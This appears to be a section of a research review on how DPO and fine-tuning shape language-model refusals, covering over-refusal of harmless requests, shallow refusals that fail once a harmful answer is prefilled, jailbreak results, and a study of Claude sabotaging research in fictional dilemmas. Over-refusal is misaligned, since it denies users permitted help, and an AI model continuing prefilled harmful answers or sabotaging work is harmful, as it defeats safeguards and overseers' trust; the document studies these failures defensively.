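The wording of refusals may matter as well as their number. *Index SLM Technical Report*, which describes Bilibili's 1.9-billion-parameter chat model, compares two ways of building DPO pairs for unsafe requests. In both, the rejected response came from the model after supervised fine-tuning. In the first, the chosen response was a refusal from a collection written by people. In the second, it was a refusal that the same model wrote when a system prompt made it refuse.

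Training on human-written refusals raised the refusal rate and caused catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of the model's earlier abilities. Training on the model's own refusals taught it to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects. The developers attribute the difference to perplexity. The human-written refusals were improbable text for this model, so learning to produce them required larger changes to the model, which also affected its other replies.

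Their example suggests a second reason. In the human-written refusal to a question about how to create a harmful computer virus, the writer apologises, says they can't answer for now and invites another question. The refusal never mentions viruses, so it would fit any prompt. The model's own refusal explains the damage viruses do and suggests ways to protect a computer. A model trained on generic refusals like the first can succeed by learning one sentence to use everywhere, while refusals like the second are tied to the harm in the request.

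The comparison supports the data explanation because it changed the refusals but apparently not the loss. However, the report gives no refusal rates for either version, and the refusals in its example differ in length and content as well as author. Either a person or a model could write specific or stock refusals, so a fair test would have people write refusals as detailed as the model's, or have the model rewrite the human refusals in its own style.

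Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines how well DPO works, and that the quality of the rejected responses may matter relatively little. Wang and colleagues got their lowest attack success rates when the model being trained wrote both the chosen and rejected responses, but they did not measure over-refusal.

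Two differences may explain why Karaman and colleagues succeeded with GPT-4o's answers while Wang and colleagues' models were least safe when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses. Phi-3 had already trained on tens of thousands of GPT-4o answers, so that style was probably no longer unlikely under the model. GPT-4o also wrote both responses in each of the 166 harmful-prompt pairs, so the model could not use authorship to tell the chosen response from the rejected one.

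### Spillover from harmful prompts

In both explanations so far, over-refusal results from a mistake in the training set-up. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* that it can also arise when the training examples are correct. They studied supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of examples: harmful requests with refusals, clearly harmless requests with helpful answers, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, also with helpful answers.

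The gradients from harmful prompts were very similar to one another. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, ten directions accounted for 78% of their total squared size, compared with 29% for harmless prompts with helpful answers. Similar gradients add up over many examples instead of partly cancelling as dissimilar ones do.

The effect on a harmless lookalike depends on two further gradients. Let *g*_refuse be the gradient of the training loss for a refusal of that prompt and *g*_help the gradient for a helpful answer. If *ḡ* is the average gradient from harmful prompts and η the learning rate, one small update on the harmful prompts changes the log-probability of the refusal relative to the helpful answer by approximately

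$$\eta\, \big\langle g_{\mathrm{refuse}} - g_{\mathrm{help}},\; \bar{g} \big\rangle$$

Suppose a user asks how to kill garden weeds, and *ḡ* has an inner product of 3 with *g*_refuse and 1 with *g*_help. Each update on harmful prompts then shifts the model towards refusing the weed question by 2η, although no example labels refusal as the preferred response to it. Training on the correct answer may not fully offset this shift if harmful prompts are more common or their gradients point in more similar directions.

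Chen and colleagues divided this shift into a part from the ten main directions and a part from all the others. On held-out lookalikes, the first part favoured refusal and outweighed the second in 70% to 84% of cases, depending on the model and the stage of training. In those cases, a small enough update is guaranteed to produce a shift towards refusal. With updates of realistic size, the predicted shifts correlated only weakly with the actual ones (0.24 to 0.37), so much of the change on individual prompts had other causes.

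Repetitive refusals alone could have produced the concentration of gradients. To check, the researchers paired harmless prompts with the same refusals they had used for the harmful ones. The ten main directions then accounted for 57%, about midway between 29% and 78%. After they subtracted each group's average gradient, the shares were 24% for harmless prompts with helpful answers, 32% for harmless prompts with refusals and 59% for harmful prompts with refusals. Repeated wording therefore explains part of the concentration, which fits the Index developers' experience with stock refusals, but the harmful prompts also contribute.

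### Removing the shared directions

Their method, GOAL, changes the updates but not the training examples. Before training on a lookalike's helpful answer, it removes the part of that example's gradient that lies along the ten main directions, while leaving the gradients from harmful prompts unchanged. It removes this part because a refusal and a helpful answer to the same prompt can share those directions, so an update meant to favour the helpful answer can raise the probability of the refusal even more. Yuan and colleagues found the same kind of entanglement between chosen and rejected responses.

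GOAL also adds a loss that separates the model's internal representations of harmful prompts from those of harmless prompts that resemble them. In Llama 2 7B, the two groups looked distinct at layer 13 but overlapped more and more in later layers.

The training set had 200 harmful prompts, 200 clearly harmless ones and 100 lookalikes. GPT-4o wrote all the target answers. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset that each model refused.

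| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | With gradient removal only | Full GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 37.8 | 41.9 | 34.0 | 29.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 73.5 | 34.0 | 28.1 | 23.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.0 | 41.0 | 30.0 | 27.0 |

In Gemma, training on correct examples increased over-refusal on this test, as expected under the spillover explanation, but reduced it from 30% to 19% on XSTest. In both Llama models, ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed data achieved about three quarters of GOAL's total reduction, so adding a hundred correctly answered lookalikes and other good examples did more than changing the updates. With the full method, safety scores on JailbreakBench stayed at 96% or higher. Human raters found 76.0% of Llama 2 7B's answers useful with GOAL, compared with 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, so the model was not just replacing refusals with unhelpful answers.

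Another test casts some doubt on how much harmful prompts contribute to over-refusal. Chen and colleagues halved the weight of these prompts in ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B. If the prompts' gradients were the main cause, over-refusal should have fallen sharply, but it fell only from 34.0% to 31.4% on OR-Bench and did not change on XSTest. The share of safe answers on JailbreakBench dropped from 96% to 86%. The researchers say their analysis doesn't establish spillover as the only cause of over-refusal.

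### Would spillover occur in DPO?

All of GOAL's evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, so applying it to DPO is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the DPO gradient for a mixed pair contains the supervised gradient of the chosen refusal, multiplied by the pair's weight. Pan and colleagues also found that one form of online DPO effectively reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

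The DPO gradient also pushes down the harmful answer, which could increase or reduce over-refusal on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If the harmful answer starts with "Sure, here are the steps", training against it may also discourage helpful answers that start the same way, increasing over-refusal. But the gradients for the refusal and the harmful answer may share some directions. Subtracting one gradient from the other would cancel those shared directions, which could reduce over-refusal. The net effect is unknown until someone measures these gradients during DPO.

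If spillover does occur in DPO, the loss and the data would cause over-refusal partly through the same process, which would explain why changing either can help. Suan would reduce spillover by training less on pairs where the model already favours the refusal. Specific, varied refusals would reduce it by making the gradients less alike, and pairs that favour answering harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would counteract it.

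### An experiment to separate the explanations

No existing study varies the loss and the data together and reports over-refusal for every combination. A suitable experiment would train the same starting model with DPO, IPO, SafeDPO and Suan on each of three sets of pairs. The first would contain harmful prompts with stock refusals as the chosen responses. The second would replace these with refusals that the model wrote for each request. The third would add lookalikes whose chosen responses are helpful answers and whose rejected responses are refusals. The explanations predict different changes in over-refusal:

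| Main cause | New loss, same pairs | Same loss, specific refusals | Same loss, lookalikes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Large fall | Little change | Little change |
| Data | Little change | Fall | Large fall |
| Spillover | Fall if the loss trains less on harmful prompts | Partial fall | Fall, but some over-refusal remains |

The comparison would need to use models with the same attack success rate. Otherwise, a loss could appear to solve over-refusal just by making the model refuse all requests less often, including harmful ones. Researchers could save several checkpoints of each model during training, try more than one learning rate for every loss, and plot over-refusal against attack success.

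Cherednichenko and Klypa have already trained their models with all four losses on both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but for HH-RLHF they report only helpfulness, which was slightly lower. Measuring over-refusal in those models would be an easy first step, although the two datasets differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which feature of the data matters.

The results so far suggest that the data is the larger cause of over-refusal. Karaman and colleagues produced severe over-refusal without DPO and then used DPO to remove most of it, and mixed data gave most of the improvement in Chen and colleagues' Llama models. The loss probably affects how strongly a model learns from one-sided data. That would explain Suan's advantage on pairs that never reward answering a harmless request, and the advantage should shrink on the third set of pairs.

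## Do trained refusals carry over to unfamiliar requests?

A model that refuses the harmful requests in its training data may still comply with harmful requests that cover other topics, use different wording or are in another language. Some earlier results were encouraging. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' models became safer on topics missing from their training data, and Staged-Competence reduced harmful responses to prompts unlike its training pairs.

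Results from longer conversations are less consistent. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained two models by DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, then tested them on three sets of attacks not used in training. The average share of safe answers rose from 61% to 71% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 43% to 78% in Qwen3 8B. On the hardest set, written by people, both models still gave unsafe answers about half the time. Over-refusal on XSTest hardly changed in Llama but rose from 7.2% to 26.0% in Qwen.

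### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Such failures may occur because refusals depend too much on how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. They called this shallow safety alignment. On 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

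The base version of the same model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach it to start one.

Qi and colleagues also compared the two versions' predictions at each token of a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. The chat model almost never started a harmful answer itself, but it continued unsafely in 42% to 57% of cases when the answer had been started for it.

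Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, found the same pattern in models they trained with DPO. Training mostly changed the first few tokens of a response. Once a response had started unsafely, the model was less likely to refuse than before training.

A model can continue a harmful reply even when its internal state contains information that the content is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and read the model's internal state at those tokens, harmful content becomes easier to detect as the reply gets longer.

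### Why a loss over whole responses allows this

Written out token by token, the DPO margin is a difference between two sums:

$$m = \beta \Big[ \sum_t \delta_{w,t} - \sum_t \delta_{l,t} \Big]$$

Here δ is the change in a token's log-probability, given the tokens before it. The loss depends only on the sum of δ over each response. Suppose the rejected response is a harmful answer of 200 tokens and beta is 0.1. Training can reach a margin of 2.0 by lowering the first token's log-probability by 20 nats and leaving the other 199 unchanged. The model will then almost never produce that exact answer, but a reply that starts with a different word could still continue in the same harmful way.

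Spreading the 20 nats evenly would lower each token's log-probability by only 0.1, which would not help much. A model that can return to refusing at any point in a response needs large changes at many positions, and the DPO loss provides only a weak gradient towards these changes once the margin is wide.

The loss permits changes at any position, so something else must concentrate them at the start of the reply. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the model's growing confidence as a reply continues. If a token has probability *p*, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − *p*. An opening "Sorry" with a probability of 2% therefore has a gradient of 0.98, while a later token with a probability of 98% has one of 0.02.

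Their proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain. But in the two Llama models they measured, the average probability levelled off at around 0.5, so later tokens should still receive a fair amount of training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer another reason in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction. Both explanations apply to supervised fine-tuning as well as DPO, so if they are right, switching to supervised training on the same refusals would not solve the problem.

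### Cutting both responses to the same length

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces POET, a method that gives early tokens more influence without changing the loss formula. It cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. If a pair contains a 20-token refusal and a 200-token harmful answer, lowering the log-probability of every token in the full answer by 0.1 nats gives a margin of 2.0 when beta is 0.1. After the cut, the same change gives a margin of only 0.2, so training has to change the first 20 tokens more.

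Xiao and colleagues trained two models on PKU-SafeRLHF, with the safer response as the chosen one, and tested them on 500 harmful instructions from AdvBench. POET raised the share of safe answers from 45.2% to 82.1% in Mistral 7B and from 78.3% to 87.3% in Llama 3 8B. They attribute the gain to safe and unsafe replies usually differing early, since safe replies open with a refusal and unsafe ones with compliance.

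This explanation doesn't fit the dataset very well. In Kumar and colleagues' audit of PKU-SafeRLHF, both responses were unsafe in about 82% of pairs, so most pairs probably did not contrast a refusal with compliance. POET may instead work by preventing differences in length from widening the margin.

Xiao and colleagues' tests on ordinary instructions support this alternative. The Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate was 12.9% with DPO and 24.7% with POET. A method that removes the effect of length by counting a random subset of tokens reached 22.4%, while one that gives early tokens more weight reached 15.1%. Xiao and colleagues did not repeat this comparison for safety.

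POET probably relies on shallow refusal rather than fixing it. It makes a model more likely to begin with a refusal, but its training pairs don't show the model how to recover once it has begun a harmful answer. It also discards the later parts of long harmful answers, so the model trains less against them. The AdvBench test can't show whether POET fixes shallow refusal, because a model would do well on it even if its only safeguard were reliably beginning with a refusal. Xiao and colleagues report no results on over-refusal or on performance under attack.

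The cut can also damage a pair. If a harmful answer opens with a long safety warning and the refusal is short, the cut may leave only the warning as the rejected response. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that POET works only if the better response is still better after the cut.

Ma and colleagues deliberately exploit shallow refusal by training a model to start every reply with an assessment of the user's intent and a stated decision to comply or refuse. After reinforcement learning on this format, 90.4% of Llama's answers and 93.4% of Qwen's were safe across five tests, compared with 69.4% and 80.2% after DPO on the same data. When they removed the stated decision but kept the assessment, safety on the human-written attacks fell below that of the original Llama model. The method also raised Llama's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 10.0% to 20.4%.

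### Teaching a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues tried to fix shallow refusal by training on examples of recovery. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, and half the time the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When given the longest harmful openings, the model continued them 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. GCG attacks succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The model's helpfulness score fell by only about two points.

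Zhao and colleagues combine such examples with a new loss, called DOOR. They argue that DPO suppresses harmful answers more than it reinforces refusals, because the weight σ(−*m*) shrinks as the margin grows, whether the refusal has become more likely or the harmful answer less likely. With beta at 0.5, as in their experiments, a 10-nat fall in the harmful answer's log-probability cuts the weight from 0.5 to 0.007, so DPO almost stops reinforcing the refusal even if it is no more likely than before.

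DOOR replaces the comparison with two separate parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, y_{l,<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The first part is supervised training on the refusal *y_w*, placed after a random number of tokens from the harmful answer *y_l*, and its weight stays at 1. The other part lowers the probability of the harmful answer. Its weight starts at 1 and drops to 0.013 once the log-probability of that answer has fallen by 10 nats. Suppressing the harmful answer therefore no longer stops the model from learning the refusal. Zhao and colleagues also train on harmless instructions to preserve general ability.

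A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing a safety-trained model, which can itself come from DPO, with the reference model. Each token's weight is the fifth root of its probability under the safety-trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, so a token that safety training has made 32 times as likely gets a weight of 2.

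The table shows percentage attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. The GCG and AutoDAN tests used requests from HarmBench, which was not in the training data.

| Training | After an unsafe start | GCG | AutoDAN | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original release | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 |
| Supervised, with recovery examples | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 |
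| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 |

After an unsafe start, supervised training with recovery examples was almost as good as DOOR, so the examples seem to matter more than the new loss in that case. Recovery examples also made DPO more robust. DOOR's advantage over supervised training was larger on GCG and AutoDAN, which suggests that lowering the probability of harmful answers also helps.

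Little of the improvement carried over to multi-turn attacks, which the training data did not include. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, DPO did better than DOOR on these attacks (44.6% against 52.5%, where lower is better), and W-DOOR did best (34.7%). DOOR can therefore teach a model to recover from a bad start without making its refusals reliable in other unfamiliar situations.

Its effect on over-refusal is unclear. Zhao and colleagues report XSTest refusal rates of about 40% even for the original models. Unsafe prompts make up 44% of XSTest, so these rates may include refusals of unsafe prompts. The rates for DOOR and W-DOOR are also identical in Llama and Gemma, which looks like a copying error.

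### Losing refusals in later training

If refusals depend on a few tokens, later training can easily disturb them. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning the Llama 2 chat model on summaries of dialogues raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same training barely changed Gemma's rate. When they limited how much training could change the first five tokens of each response, Llama's rate was only 3.2%, and its summaries were nearly as good. This limit protects the existing refusals, but they still depend on a few tokens.

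Later preference fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can also weaken refusals, according to *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), which recommends retesting a model's safety after such training.

### Refusing for a reason

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, argue that refusals are shallow in another sense, because models refuse without reasoning about why a request is harmful. To test this, they looked for the attention heads (components that combine information from different tokens) most useful for reasoning in each model. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell right answers to common-sense questions from wrong ones, then disabled the best-scoring 10% of heads in the first 11 layers.

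In Llama 2 7B, accuracy on the questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, while the share of safe answers to harmful requests went from 100% to 99.6%. Two other Llama models showed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues conclude that refusals don't depend on reasoning.

The test supports a narrower conclusion, partly because many of the harmful requests were so blatant that a model could recognise them without much reasoning. Requests with less obvious harm would be a better test. A guard model judged the answers, and it could count a damaged model's nonsense as safe.

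Their remedy, like ERPO, starts with supervised training on written reasoning. When they examined the remaining failures, about 15% combined sound reasoning with an unsafe answer, or faulty reasoning with a safe one. Ordinary DPO can overlook such mismatches because it adds the reasoning and the answer together. Alignment-Weighted DPO calculates a separate DPO loss for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_j \mathcal{L}_j + w_a \mathcal{L}_a, \qquad w_j = \frac{d_j}{d_j + d_a}, \qquad w_a = \frac{d_a}{d_j + d_a}$$

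A judge model scores how harmful each part is. *d_j* is the difference in score between the chosen and rejected reasoning, and *d_a* is the difference in score between the answers. If the reasoning differs by 1 point and the answers by 3, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. In the earlier example, widening the gap between the answers by 20 nats lowered the ordinary DPO loss to 0.127. With these weights, the loss would fall only to 0.27, because the reasoning did not improve.

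If the chosen response has the safer answer but the more harmful reasoning, the formula gives the reasoning a negative weight. This rightly trains the model towards the less harmful reasoning, but the loss for the reasoning has no lower limit, which could make training unstable.

Hu and colleagues built their pairs from WildJailbreak and tested the models on SORRY-Bench, which rewords harmful requests in 20 ways. The table shows average attack success rates in percent.

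| Model | Before training | Supervised refusals | Supervised refusals with reasoning | DPO | Alignment-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.3 | 26.0 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0 | 9.2 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.4 | 30.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 0.9 |

Most of the improvement came before the weighted DPO stage. The DPO models in the table appear to have started from supervised refusals without reasoning and to have used different preference pairs, so the last two columns don't isolate the effect of the weights. In a fairer comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with the same pairs, weighted DPO was still safer than ordinary DPO and scored higher on general knowledge.

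The clearest evidence that reasoning helps refusals carry over comes from non-English requests. Llama 2's attack success rate on these was 50.3% after supervised training on refusals, 26.4% after DPO, and 7.8% after supervised training on refusals with reasoning. Weighted DPO reduced the rate further, to 4.1%. Hu and colleagues measured general knowledge but not over-refusal, so some of these gains may come from models also refusing harmless requests.

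The method is also sensitive to its settings. On Llama 3.2 3B, a learning rate five times the best value raised average attack success from 0.6% to 6.9% and cut the general knowledge score from 48.5% to 26.1%.

### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its Claude models, also suggests that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour carries over better than giving it examples alone. The researchers mainly used supervised fine-tuning and did not study DPO. They tested whether a model would itself misbehave in fictional dilemmas, for example by sabotaging research, rather than whether it refused harmful requests.

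Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the assistant behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

Training on a dataset in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement on the original test with one twenty-eighth as much text, and better results in the audits. A low attack success rate on requests that resemble the training pairs may therefore be a poor predictor of how a DPO-trained model will handle unfamiliar ones.
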